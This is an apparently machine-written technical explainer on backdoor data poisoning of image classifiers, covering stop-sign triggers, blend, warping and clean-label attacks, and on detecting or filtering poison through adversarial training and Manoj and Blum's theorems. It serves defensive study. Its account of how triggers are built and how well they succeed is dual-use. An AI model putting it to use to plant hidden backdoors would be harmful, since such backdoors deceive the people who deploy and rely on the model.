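# Using adversarial training to detect data poisoning

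## Background: poisoned training data and adversarial training

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on the data errs in a way the attacker has chosen. Adversarial training, which comes from a related field, trains a model to keep its answer when someone changes an input slightly. Its original purpose was to protect trained models against manipulated inputs. Whether it can also help find poisoned examples in a training set is a separate question.

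Poisoning is possible because many developers gather their training data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways an outsider can poison a dataset. They can put corrupted files on the web for a crawler to collect, or send examples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from conversation, picked up offensive statements from its users.

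### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example of data poisoning uses traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took 8,612 images of American road signs, which a network had to classify as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and added the copies to the training set.

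Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels. The altered stop signs have the same shape and lettering as the unaltered ones but a different label, and the yellow square can explain the difference. The network therefore learns a rule about the square in addition to the ordinary rules for signs. In the test, it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The experimenters then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

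The square is the trigger. The backdoor is the planted behaviour, which appears only when an input carries the trigger. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) counts only test images whose true class is not the target, since a real speed-limit sign with a sticker on it would otherwise count as a successful attack.

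An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger. On signs without a sticker, the poisoned network scored 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data. With handwritten digits, one of the poisoned networks made slightly fewer errors on clean images than the network trained on clean data (0.48% against 0.50%). Drawing the test set from the same poisoned source would not help either, because any stop sign with a sticker would have the false label, and the network's wrong answer would count as right.

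Gu and colleagues considered a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training. Searching a dataset for poison makes sense under a narrower threat model, in which the attacker can add or alter some share of the training examples (the poison rate) and can later show inputs to the finished model, but cannot touch the training code or the weights. The defender holds the whole dataset and decides how to train on it, without knowing whether it contains poison, where the poison is or what the trigger looks like. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that even this weaker attacker, knowing neither the model nor the rest of the data, achieved an attack success rate above 90% on a face-recognition system with around 50 poisoned photographs in a training set of about 600,000.

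### Other aims, and true or false labels

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, describes two kinds of poisoning besides the backdoor. One is the "targeted" attack, which needs no trigger. The attacker picks particular test inputs in advance, such as one photograph of a particular stop sign, and alters the training data so that the model misclassifies them. Goldblum and colleagues explain a common technique, feature collision. The attacker takes correctly labelled photographs of speed-limit signs and changes their pixels slightly, until a network's internal representation of them is close to its representation of the chosen stop-sign photograph. A model trained on the altered photographs tends to classify everything in that region of its representation space as "speed limit", including the stop sign.

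Accuracy-degrading poisoning, which the survey calls indiscriminate, makes the model perform worse on inputs in general. For example, an attacker can fill spam messages with words from legitimate mail, and the spam filter SpamBayes, trained on these messages, starts to reject legitimate mail. Accuracy on clean test data falls, so the developer gets a warning.

The stickered stop signs are dirty-label poison, meaning that their labels are visibly wrong. In clean-label poisoning the labels are correct, so the attacker would alter only pictures of real speed-limit signs and leave them labelled "speed limit". This is harder to do. Turner and colleagues tried the simplest version, putting the trigger only on correctly labelled images, and even at 25% poisoning the attack success rate passed 50% for just one class. The model could already recognise those pictures from their contents, so it could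 learn to classify them without relying on the trigger. An effective clean-label attack has to make the model rely on the trigger, for instance by making the picture itself harder to recognise.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) states the usual view that clean-label attacks need a higher poison rate and still succeed less often. This is only a tendency, since the clean-label attack in *Narcissus* (2022) works with 0.05% of the training set poisoned. Whether an attack is clean-label matters a good deal for detection, because a false label is itself a clue and clean-label poison has no false labels.

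### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer for input x departs from the label y. A network can do very well by this standard and still change its answer when someone alters every pixel by an amount that no viewer would notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the remedy as a min-max problem:

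$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

W, on the right, is the highest loss an example can reach under any change δ from the set S of allowed changes. The minimum is taken over the weights, to make the average of W over the data distribution D, called the robust loss, as small as possible. On a finite training set, this average becomes a sum with one term per example, as in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022), and a detector can inspect those terms one by one.

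The altered versions x + δ make up the perturbation set of x. The usual choice is the L∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale, a radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8. Other perturbation sets limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (L2), allow shifts in pixel positions instead of values, or limit a distance that a neural network computes to approximate human perception.

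No formula yields the worst δ for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

For a single training image the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the image's perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would increase the loss.
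3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Wherever a pixel now lies more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection Π.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then use the resulting image, with its original label, for a normal update of the weights.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the search took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8. Seven such steps could change a pixel's value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the radius. The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst version of an image. But across 100,000 restarts on individual images, the losses it reached lay close together with no outliers, which is decent evidence that it rarely falls far short of the highest possible loss.

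Adversarial training requires more computation, here seven extra gradient calculations for every update, and reduces accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy falls further as the radius grows. In experiments by Gao and colleagues on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy went from about 94% with ordinary training to roughly 80% at 12/255 and 70% at 16/255. Someone who only wants to find poison can discard the robust model afterwards and train another, so the final model need not be less accurate. The drop in accuracy still matters for detection, because a model that fits many clean examples badly may make those look suspicious as well.

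Adversarial training relies on the robustness prior, the assumption that the right classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the perturbation set. This is a fairly safe assumption for photographs at a small radius, since changing a stop sign's pixel values by 8 does not make it a speed-limit sign. The assumption fails at a large radius. Mądry and colleagues note that if every pixel can move by more than half its range, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right about all of them. The prior's implications for poisoned data are less obvious. A robust model may be unable to fit poisoned examples, which would expose them, but robust training can also strengthen a backdoor.

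### The triggers that recur

Most experiments use the same few image triggers. The simplest, now called BadNets, is a small fixed patch, such as a 3 × 3 checkerboard in one corner, usually paired with a false label. The Trojan trigger is also a patch, but *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) computes its pixels to strongly activate chosen neurons in an existing network. The original attack then retrains that network to link those neurons to the target class.

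The Blend attack, from Chen and colleagues, overlays a faint picture k, such as Hello Kitty or random noise, on the whole image x to produce αk + (1 − α)x. At α = 0.2, the setting in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), a pixel can change by up to 51/255, so even this faint trigger can fall far outside a perturbation set of radius 8/255.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) shifts the image's contents very slightly along a smooth, fixed warping field instead of adding a pattern. People asked to tell doctored images from genuine ones were wrong 28% of the time with WaNet and 7.4% with a patch.

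SSBA and IAB vary the trigger from image to image. In SSBA (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*), a network hides the same short string in every picture as invisible noise that depends on the picture. In IAB (Nguyen and Tran, 2020, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*), a generator network draws a separate pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image does not work on another. In the original IAB and WaNet attacks, the attacker also controls the training, so both may be somewhat weaker when a study uses them only to poison the data.

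CLB, which some papers call LC, is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. In its common form, the attacker takes images from the target class, runs projected gradient descent against a separate model to make them hard to recognise, stamps a patch on them and leaves the true label in place. The victim's model then learns to rely on the patch. CLB poison is therefore made with the same search that adversarial training uses.

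### Three goals and their measures

A defender may only want to know whether the dataset contains any poison, which is enough to justify dropping a supplier. Flagging goes further and identifies the individual examples to remove or inspect. A defender can also skip the search and train a model that is safe even with the poison still in the data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, separates detecting malicious samples from detecting and removing backdoors in models. Research reports that blur these goals are easy to misread. When Gao and colleagues find that an adversarially trained model ignores a trigger, they have a safer model but no list of the images that carried it. A model that fully learned the backdoor could still be useful for flagging if poisoned examples stand out in some measurement of the model.

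Evaluating safe training requires measuring the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean inputs. Evaluating an alarm for poisoned datasets requires measuring how often it detects them and how often it goes off on clean datasets. Evaluating a method that flags individual examples requires measuring recall, the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

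Turner and colleagues tested a simple filter for poisoned data. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were dirty-label poison. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, which is a recall of about 20% and a precision of about 7%. A random draw of 300 would have contained fewer than one poisoned image on average, so the ranking is informative. But removing those 300 images would also discard about 280 clean ones and leave about 80 poisoned ones in the training set, more than the 50 or so that Chen and colleagues needed for their backdoor in a much larger set.

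Precision also depends heavily on how rare the poison is. Suppose 0.2% of the images are poisoned, and a method catches all 100 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 499 clean images, and its precision would be 17%. If 5% of the images were poisoned, the same method's precision would be 84%.

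## The geometric argument: when a robust classifier cannot fit a poisoned example

When a dirty-label attack uses a small trigger, a poisoned image of a stop sign is very close to a clean one but has a different label. An ordinarily trained model can fit both by changing its prediction somewhere between the two images. Adversarial training penalises a change that close to a clean image, so a robust model may be unable to fit both. Manoj and Blum (2021) used this observation to detect poison in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*.

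Let x be a clean stop sign and x′ a copy with the trigger and the label "speed limit", and suppose that x′ lies in the perturbation set of x. A classifier that predicts "stop" throughout that set does not fit the false label of x′. If it instead predicts "speed limit" at x′, its prediction changes within the perturbation set of x, so x has a high robust loss. This conflict arises for any architecture, because every classifier assigns one label to each input. If clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, the robust loss is lowest when the classifier fails to fit the poisoned ones, so a defender can look for them among the examples with the highest loss.

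The argument needs four premises:

1. The trigger is within reach of the perturbation set. If it moves the image too far, the classifier can switch its answer in the gap.
2. The label is false. A poisoned speed-limit sign that is still labelled "speed limit" agrees with its neighbours.
3. The poison is in the minority. Otherwise, giving up the clean examples may be the cheaper solution.
4. The clean data are robustly learnable, meaning that training can find a classifier with the right answer throughout the perturbation sets of nearly all clean examples. If it can't, many clean examples have a high loss too.

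Manoj and Blum require that the trigger leave the true class unchanged, as a sticker on a stop sign does. Under their assumptions, the true classifier has robust loss on every poisoned example and on no clean one, and their formal guarantees build on this. The premise that poisoned examples are a minority is usually reasonable, since attackers don't need many. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one can be enough.

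### An example in the plane

The following example is invented. Inputs are points in the plane, and the classes are plus and minus. A classifier is a pair of weights w = (w₁, w₂) that predicts plus when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, so its boundary is a line through the origin. A point's distance from the boundary is |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂| divided by the length of w. The perturbation set is a disc, so a classifier fits a point robustly if the point is on the correct side of the line and at least the disc's radius away from it.

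The clean data consist of two points, (1, 0) labeled plus and (−1, 0) labeled minus. The trigger adds c to the second coordinate, which is zero in all clean data. The attacker adds the trigger to the minus point and changes its label, which gives the poisoned example (−1, c) labeled plus. Manoj and Blum study the same kind of trigger in many dimensions, where it points in a direction in which the clean data have no component. They prove that ordinary training of a linear classifier then learns the backdoor.

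With a small trigger, c = 0.5, the classifier w = (1, 4) gives the three points the scores 1, −1 and −1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1, so it fits all of them, including the poisoned one. But w has length √17, about 4.12, so the line passes only 0.24 from each clean point. Moving a clean point by 0.25 in the right direction changes its predicted label.

If we now require a radius of 0.5, a robust classifier would have to label the point (−1, 0.25) both minus and plus, because it is 0.25 away from both the clean minus point and the poisoned plus point. So no classifier, straight or curved, fits all three points robustly. The classifier w = (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate, keeps both clean points at a distance of 1 from its boundary and misclassifies only the poison. Any line that fits the poison robustly fails on both clean points, so minimising the number of robust errors leads to w = (1, 0) or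 a classifier close to it. The poisoned example is then the only one with a high loss.

A large trigger, c = 5, gives the opposite result. The classifier w = (0.6, 0.8) classifies every point correctly, with the clean points 0.6 from the line and the poisoned point 3.4 from it. It has no robust errors at radius 0.5, whereas w = (1, 0) still has one. Adversarial training therefore favors learning the backdoor, and the poisoned point can't be identified from the loss.

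### The twice-the-radius rule

If two inputs are a distance D apart, their midpoint is D/2 from each. When D is less than twice the perturbation radius, the midpoint lies in both perturbation sets, so a classifier cannot robustly give the two inputs different labels.

For the converse, suppose that every two examples with different labels are at least twice the radius apart, and assign each input to the class of its nearest example. An input within one radius of a stop sign is then at least one radius from every example of another class, so the classifier labels it "stop". (At exactly twice the radius the sets touch at a point, which makes no practical difference.) *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any number of classes and any distance metric. The separation is also necessary, since two inputs with different labels can both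 be robustly fitted only if they are at least twice the radius apart.

In the plane example the poisoned point is c away from the clean minus point, so at radius 0.5 a robust fit needs c ≥ 1. A straight boundary needs a somewhat larger c. Its unit vector w, at angle θ to the horizontal axis, must satisfy cos θ ≥ 0.5 for the clean points and c sin θ − cos θ ≥ 0.5 for the poisoned one. The required c is smallest at the steepest permitted angle, 60 degrees, where c ≥ 2/√3, about 1.155. At that value exactly one line works, although many lines fit the three points without the robustness requirement. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) has a similar picture of one robust line among many accurate ones. For c between 1 and 1.155, only a curved boundary can fit the poisoned point robustly, so a less flexible model would expose slightly larger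 triggers.

When a trigger is between one and two radii long, a robust classifier may fit the poisoned point's label without the required margin. At c = 0.8, for example, the line w = (0.5, 0.866) keeps the clean points at the required distance of 0.5 and puts the poisoned point on the plus side, but only 0.19 from the boundary. A defender who checked only whether the model reproduces each training label would miss the poison, but the loss on the worst perturbed version of each example would reveal it.

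A clean-label poison might sit at (1, 0.5) with label plus. Its close neighbour (1, 0) has the same label, and the minus point, (−1, 0), is 2.06 away. The classifier w = (1, 0) fits all three points, each at a distance of 1 from the boundary, so the points don't conflict and the poison is not flagged. However, the trigger fails against a model that is robust at the minus point. Adding 0.5 to that point's second coordinate stays within its perturbation set, so the model still predicts minus.

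### From the plane to pixels

Under the L∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value. With the usual radius of 8/255, a poisoned image and its clean original conflict only if every pixel value differs by less than 16/255. A patch that turns a black pixel white changes it by 255/255, about sixteen times that limit, however small the patch is. Under this rule, a robust model can therefore learn such a patch, and in some experiments adversarial training strengthens the backdoor.

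Increasing the radius extends the argument to larger pixel changes but soon conflicts with the fourth premise. The argument applies to a black-to-white change only at a radius above half the pixel range, where the robustness prior fails. Yang and colleagues' measurements give a tighter limit for CIFAR-10. The two closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, or 54/255, so a classifier that fits all the clean images robustly exists up to a radius of about 27/255. The argument would apply to the Blend trigger at α = 0.2, which changes a pixel by at most 51/255, at a radius just below that limit. However, Gao and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images drops steeply at radii well below it.

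Whether a poisoned example conflicts with its clean original also depends on the distance measure. Changing one pixel from black to white moves an image as far in L∞ as changing a whole patch from black to white. In L2, the one-pixel change has a distance of √3, about 1.7, because it affects three colour channels. This is less than twice an L2 radius of 1, which researchers use on CIFAR-10, so at that radius the one-pixel trigger conflicts with its clean original. A 3 × 3 patch can reach an L2 distance of about 5.2, which is enough to avoid the conflict.

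### Which neighbours the poison has

A false label produces a contradiction only if a clean input of another class is nearby. Yang and colleagues gave all CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. Training images with different labels were still at least 0.125 apart, twice the separation that a radius of 8/255 requires, so some classifier could fit all the random labels robustly.

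The argument depends on whether the original image stays in the training set. Gu and colleagues kept the original stop signs, so each poisoned image had a clean counterpart that differed only by the trigger. If the attacker replaces the original instead, there may be no clean training image close enough to conflict with the poisoned one. The poisoned label then conflicts only with the correct labels of stop signs outside the dataset. A flexible network could classify a small region around each poisoned image as "speed limit" without any robust loss on the training set.

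The minority premise also depends on the neighbourhood. Suppose that the perturbation sets of n clean stop signs and m poisoned ones share some input, and that the model gives this input a probability p of being a speed-limit sign and 1 − p of being a stop sign. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the total robust loss of these examples is at least

$$-m\ln p \;-\; n\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at p = m/(m + n). Each poisoned example then has a loss of ln((m + n)/m) and each clean one a loss of ln((m + n)/n). With nine clean examples to one poisoned, these are 2.30 and 0.11, a clear difference. With one of each, both are 0.69, and the loss cannot separate them. A poisoned copy whose only close neighbour is its own original is in this second position, even if just 1% of the dataset is poisoned. The model then has to favour the clean label for some other reason, such as what it has learned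 from all the other stop signs. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) treats the general two-class case with a conflict graph, which links two examples of different classes whenever their perturbation sets overlap.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, show that random wrong labels do little by themselves to make a classifier vulnerable. They prove that, with enough training data, any classifier that fits such labels is vulnerable to small changes on a substantial share of inputs, but for images the size of MNIST's handwritten digits and a perturbation radius of 0.2, this takes roughly 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. A better proof would not remove the problem in general, because on a sphere in d dimensions, even 1.01ᵈ random points lie so far apart that some classifier can fit all the wrong labels and remain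 robust almost everywhere. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, reach a similar result for linear models produced by adversarial training. A small trigger is harder for a robust classifier to fit than random wrong labels, because the trigger has to work on inputs that are close to clean ones.

### What a robust model can learn and what it will learn

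The rule determines which labels a robust classifier can fit, but not which classifier training will find. Experiments with false labels show that training can fail to fit labels the rule allows and can fit labels it excludes.

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained networks at a radius of 8/255. Yang and colleagues' measurements indicate that a robust fit exists, but standard adversarial training failed to converge. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the radius did not help. However, a variant called TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy, even on the altered images. Its loss is the sum of the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and a penalty for answers that change within the perturbation set, so a network can memorise the images first and make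 its answers stable later.

Dong and colleagues attribute the failure of the standard method to unstable gradients. To test this, they began with the ordinary loss and gradually shifted all the weight to the worst-case loss. Training on random labels then converged, even though the final objective was the same one that had failed before. So even with the same data and radius, whether a poisoned example has a high loss may depend on how the defender schedules the training. These experiments are an extreme case, since entirely random labels contain no true pattern for the network to learn.

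Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, ran a test closer to poisoning. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, about 9,000 digits, and trained at a radius of 0.3. An ordinary network fitted every label, while the robust one misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of them from the relabelled group. Flagging the misclassified examples would therefore be almost perfectly precise, but it would catch only about one in eight of the false labels, assuming a tenth of the random labels happened to be correct. The low recall is unsurprising under the rule, because differently labelled examples conflict only when they are within 0.6 of each other. In Yang and colleagues' fully relabelled MNIST, a digit's nearest differently labelled neighbour was 0.90 away on average.

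Robust training can also fail to fit clean examples that the rule would allow it to fit. Sanyal and colleagues found that robust models fail to fit unusual but correctly labelled images, such as a rare kind of cat, and do not distinguish them from mislabelled ones. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, their network's training accuracy fell from 99.98% with ordinary training to 86.03% with robust training at an L2 radius of 1.

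This is a weakness of training rather than of the data. To show that a robust solution exists, Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the CIFAR-10 test images, and the networks classified 99.99% of those images correctly under attack. Normal adversarial training reached 43.5% on test images and about 93.5% on training images. The 6.5% of training images it got wrong amount to roughly 3,300 clean images, while a poison rate of 1% would mean 500 poisoned ones. A defender who flagged every example the model misclassified under attack would therefore flag mostly clean images, even if all the poison were among them. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST for their trial partly because a network can learn its clean version reasonably robustly, which makes any extra loss from poison easier to see.

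## Theorems on detecting and filtering poisoned data

Manoj and Blum extend the geometric argument from individual pairs of examples to whole datasets. They prove when a backdoor attack is possible, when adversarial training exposes it, and when defenders can use a robust model to remove the poison. Their theorems cover two-class problems, such as telling stop signs from speed-limit signs.

### Patch functions and memorization capacity

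In this framework, a true classifier h* gives every input its correct label and belongs to H, the class of classifiers the learner can choose from. A patch function alters an input, for example by adding a sticker, without changing its true label: h*(patch(x)) = h*(x). If h* is linear, adding a fixed vector perpendicular to its weight vector is a patch function. So is adding any vector shorter than the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest data point.

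The attacker picks a patch function and a target class, draws m examples of the other class, patches them, labels them as the target class and adds them to the clean data. The learner chooses the classifier in H with the fewest training errors. The attack succeeds if some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned examples perfectly and the chosen classifier assigns nearly all patched inputs to the target class, however many clean examples there are.

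Such an attack needs a class H that can fit extra rules about inputs that never occur in clean data. Memorization capacity measures how many such rules H can fit. It is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of giving each set a label, some classifier in H produces those labels and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1. The capacity is at most the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way.

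The test for whether an attack exists counts only sets of patched inputs from the non-target class. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if and only if the capacity is at least 1. If it is, some classifier fits both the clean data and the poison, and with enough examples of each, a learner that fits both will also generalise to both. Conversely, suppose that an attack succeeds. If patched inputs had positive probability in clean data, a classifier that gave them the target label would make errors on clean data, and the attack would not stay hidden. So patched inputs have probability zero in clean data. Since H contains one classifier that labels them correctly and another that labels them as the attacker wants, the capacity is at least 1. A capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once.

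For linear classifiers in d dimensions whose clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s. The proof adds a large weight to h* along each unused direction. Clean inputs have no component in these directions, so their scores stay the same. If a patch shifts an input along one of them, the new weight determines its label. The earlier example in the plane had d = 2 and s = 1, so there was one direction for the trigger. If d is large enough compared with s, the attacker doesn't need to know the subspace, because a random direction works with high probability.

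The capacity is zero for linear classifiers when the clean data fill a convex region, because a linear classifier that is correct almost everywhere in the region is correct throughout its interior. More flexible classifiers can have positive capacity even then. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label changes s times along the interval, and H allows d changes. The capacity is then at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, since flipping the label at a single point takes two extra changes.

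The number of poisoned examples in the proof depends on the VC dimension and the desired attack success rate, but not on the size of the clean dataset, so the poison rate can be tiny. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* points out that this number can still be very large, and instead uses a single example with a large norm. In the general proof for linear classifiers, the required norm grows with the size of the training set, although much smaller norms sufficed in experiments. An example that far from the clean data would not conflict with any clean example, so a robust classifier could fit it.

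### A robust classifier or a rejected dataset

These attacks assume a learner that only counts ordinary training errors. In Theorem 6, Manoj and Blum consider a stricter linear learner. The clean data have margin γ, and a patch moves an input by at most γ. The learner may only use weight vectors of length at most 1/γ, and an example counts as fitted only if its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Some such vector fits all the clean data, but with enough clean and poisoned examples, none fits the combined dataset.

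The proof supposes that a weight vector within the length limit of 1/γ did reach zero loss. It would then generalise, so some stop sign would score −1 or lower while its patched version scored 1 or higher. A rise of 2 over a distance of at most γ requires a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, which is twice the limit. This is the linear form of the twice-the-radius rule. The theorem shows only that the loss is above zero, not by how much, and the learner has to know γ to set the limit.

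Theorem 14 applies the same idea to general classes of classifiers. For a dataset S and a set F of allowed patch functions, which includes leaving the input alone, the robust loss is

$$L_F(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{\text{patch}\in F}\;\mathbf{1}\{h(\text{patch}(x))\neq y\}.$$

This is the share of examples that some allowed patch causes h to misclassify. From here on, ε is no longer a radius but the error rate that the learner will tolerate. The algorithm has three steps.

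1. Find the classifier in H with the lowest robust loss on S.
2. If that loss is at most 2ε, accept the classifier.
3. Otherwise, reject the dataset as corrupted.

The theorem requires enough clean examples for uniform convergence, which means every classifier in H has nearly the same robust loss on the sample as on new clean data. If the dataset is mostly clean and the loss is low, the accepted classifier is robust on new data, and no allowed patch works as a trigger.

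For a heavily poisoned dataset, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learner finds a classifier with low robust loss on the whole dataset. Since the classifier does well on the clean examples, it predicts "stop" for nearly all stop signs under every allowed patch, including the attacker's. But it also fits the poisoned examples, which are a random sample of patched stop signs labelled "speed limit", so it predicts "speed limit" for nearly all stop signs with the attacker's patch. These predictions contradict each other, so the loss must be high and the algorithm rejects the dataset.

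The learner thus gets either a robust classifier or a rejection, but never a list of poisoned examples. Acceptance also isn't evidence that the data is clean. The true classifier errs only on the poisoned examples, so its robust loss equals the poison rate, and the minimum robust loss can't be higher than that. With ε = 1%, the algorithm therefore accepts any dataset with a poison rate of 2% or less, such as a training set of 50,000 images with 1,000 poisoned. The resulting classifier is still safe, because even if all its errors fell on clean examples, its robust loss on them would be only slightly above 2%. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which restates the framework, likewise makes detection conditional on "sufficiently many" poisoned examples.

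The true classifier has zero robust loss on a clean dataset. As long as the assumptions hold, the algorithm therefore never rejects clean data, and a rejection proves that the dataset is poisoned.

### Filtering and robust generalization

Manoj and Blum then compare removing poisoned data with learning in spite of it. "Backdoor filtering" is the task of finding a subset of the data on which adversarial training produces a robust classifier. "Robust generalization" is the task of producing such a classifier by any means. They show that a solution to either problem nearly always yields a solution to the other.

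Theorem 17 shows that, for poison rates up to 1/3, adversarial training on suitably filtered data gives a classifier with low robust loss on new data. The filter must remove at most a fraction ε of the clean examples, and some classifier must be able to fit the remaining data with a robust loss of about ε. The filter may leave some poison behind, as long as there is too little to affect this result.

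Theorem 18 goes the other way, for poison rates up to 1/6. It starts from a learner that still produces a robust classifier when the poison rate is twice as high as the actual one, and turns this learner into a filter:

1. Minimise the robust loss on the whole dataset. If the result is at most a fixed multiple of ε, return the dataset unchanged.
2. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
3. Run the poison-tolerant learner on each half separately.
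4. Let each model classify the half that it was not trained on, and delete every example that it gets wrong.

A patched stop sign in the left half is labelled "speed limit". The model trained on the right half ignores the patch and predicts "stop", so the filter deletes the example. Each model filters only the half it was not trained on, because it may have memorised false labels in its own half. Unlike the test in Theorem 14, this procedure flags individual examples.

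The proof also shows that, in a dataset of m examples with poison rate α, the filter deletes at most 2εm clean examples and leaves at most 6εαm poisoned ones. With 50,000 examples, a poison rate of 10% and ε = 1%, it would delete at most 1,000 clean examples and miss at most 300 of the 5,000 poisoned ones. This gives a recall of at least 94% and a precision of at least 82%, provided the dataset is large enough for the theorem to apply. When poison is rarer, adversarial training can still produce a robust model, so the first step may return every example without showing the defender which ones are poisoned.

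The limits of 1/3 and 1/6 differ by a factor of two because a random split can put more poison in one half of the data than in the other. The proof allows for a half with 1.5 times the overall poisoning rate, which a learner that tolerates twice the overall rate can handle. Manoj and Blum regard the gap between the limits as a limitation of their analysis.

A larger limitation is that Theorem 18 assumes a learner that already learns robustly from poisoned data. Adversarial training alone has a much weaker guarantee. On data with a poison rate of 10%, the true classifier has a robust loss of 10%, so the classifier that minimises robust loss has a loss of at most 10%. But in the worst case, all its errors fall on clean examples, and its robust loss on clean data is then about 11%, whereas the filter in the example above needs 1%. Theorem 18 shows that filtering is essentially no harder than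 learning robustly from poisoned data, but it does not give a method for either.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theorems assume that the learner knows the set F of allowed patches and that the attacker chooses the trigger from F. In practice the defender has to guess F, and an L∞ ball wide enough to include a black-to-white patch would violate the robustness prior. The MNIST trial avoids this problem by applying the same limit to the trigger and the adversarial training.

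The learner must also find the classifier with the lowest robust loss. Manoj and Blum warn that this may be computationally intractable, although efficient methods exist for linear classifiers with suitable perturbation sets. For deep networks, both the search for the worst patch and the training are only approximate. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the robust training error on clean CIFAR-10 was 6.5%, so the algorithm would have rejected the dataset with ε = 1%. A defender would need a trusted dataset of the same kind to learn what loss is normal.

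Uniform convergence requires the robust loss to have a finite VC dimension, and enough data for that dimension. Linear classifiers have a finite robust-loss VC dimension under common perturbation sets, but some classes with a finite VC dimension have a robust loss with an infinite one. Manoj and Blum add that VC arguments do not explain why deep networks generalise, so their result does not necessarily apply to those networks. The same CIFAR-10 networks did far worse under attack on test images than on training images. A low robust loss on the training set therefore does not guarantee robustness on new inputs, and a network could fit poisoned examples individually.

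The theorems also assume dirty labels. Clean-label poison causes no robust error for the true classifier, so it does not raise the minimum loss, and the split-half filter has no false labels to detect. An accepted classifier is still safe under clean-label attacks, because its safety depends only on the robust loss on clean examples. Finally, the theorems assume that the attacker adds poison to an intact random sample. An attacker who replaces chosen clean examples could leave a sample that no longer represents the clean data.

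### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because nothing in the data separates a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on the modified dataset tended to classify other things with hats on as cats. Yet the poisoned images were correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats, which could easily occur in an unpoisoned dataset.

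An attacker may not need to poison the training data. In unmodified ImageNet, tennis balls are so strongly associated with one class that adding a ball to another image can change a model's prediction to "tennis ball". Antlers have a similar effect for the deer class in CIFAR-10. A detector that flagged every feature that can change predictions in this way would flag clean data.

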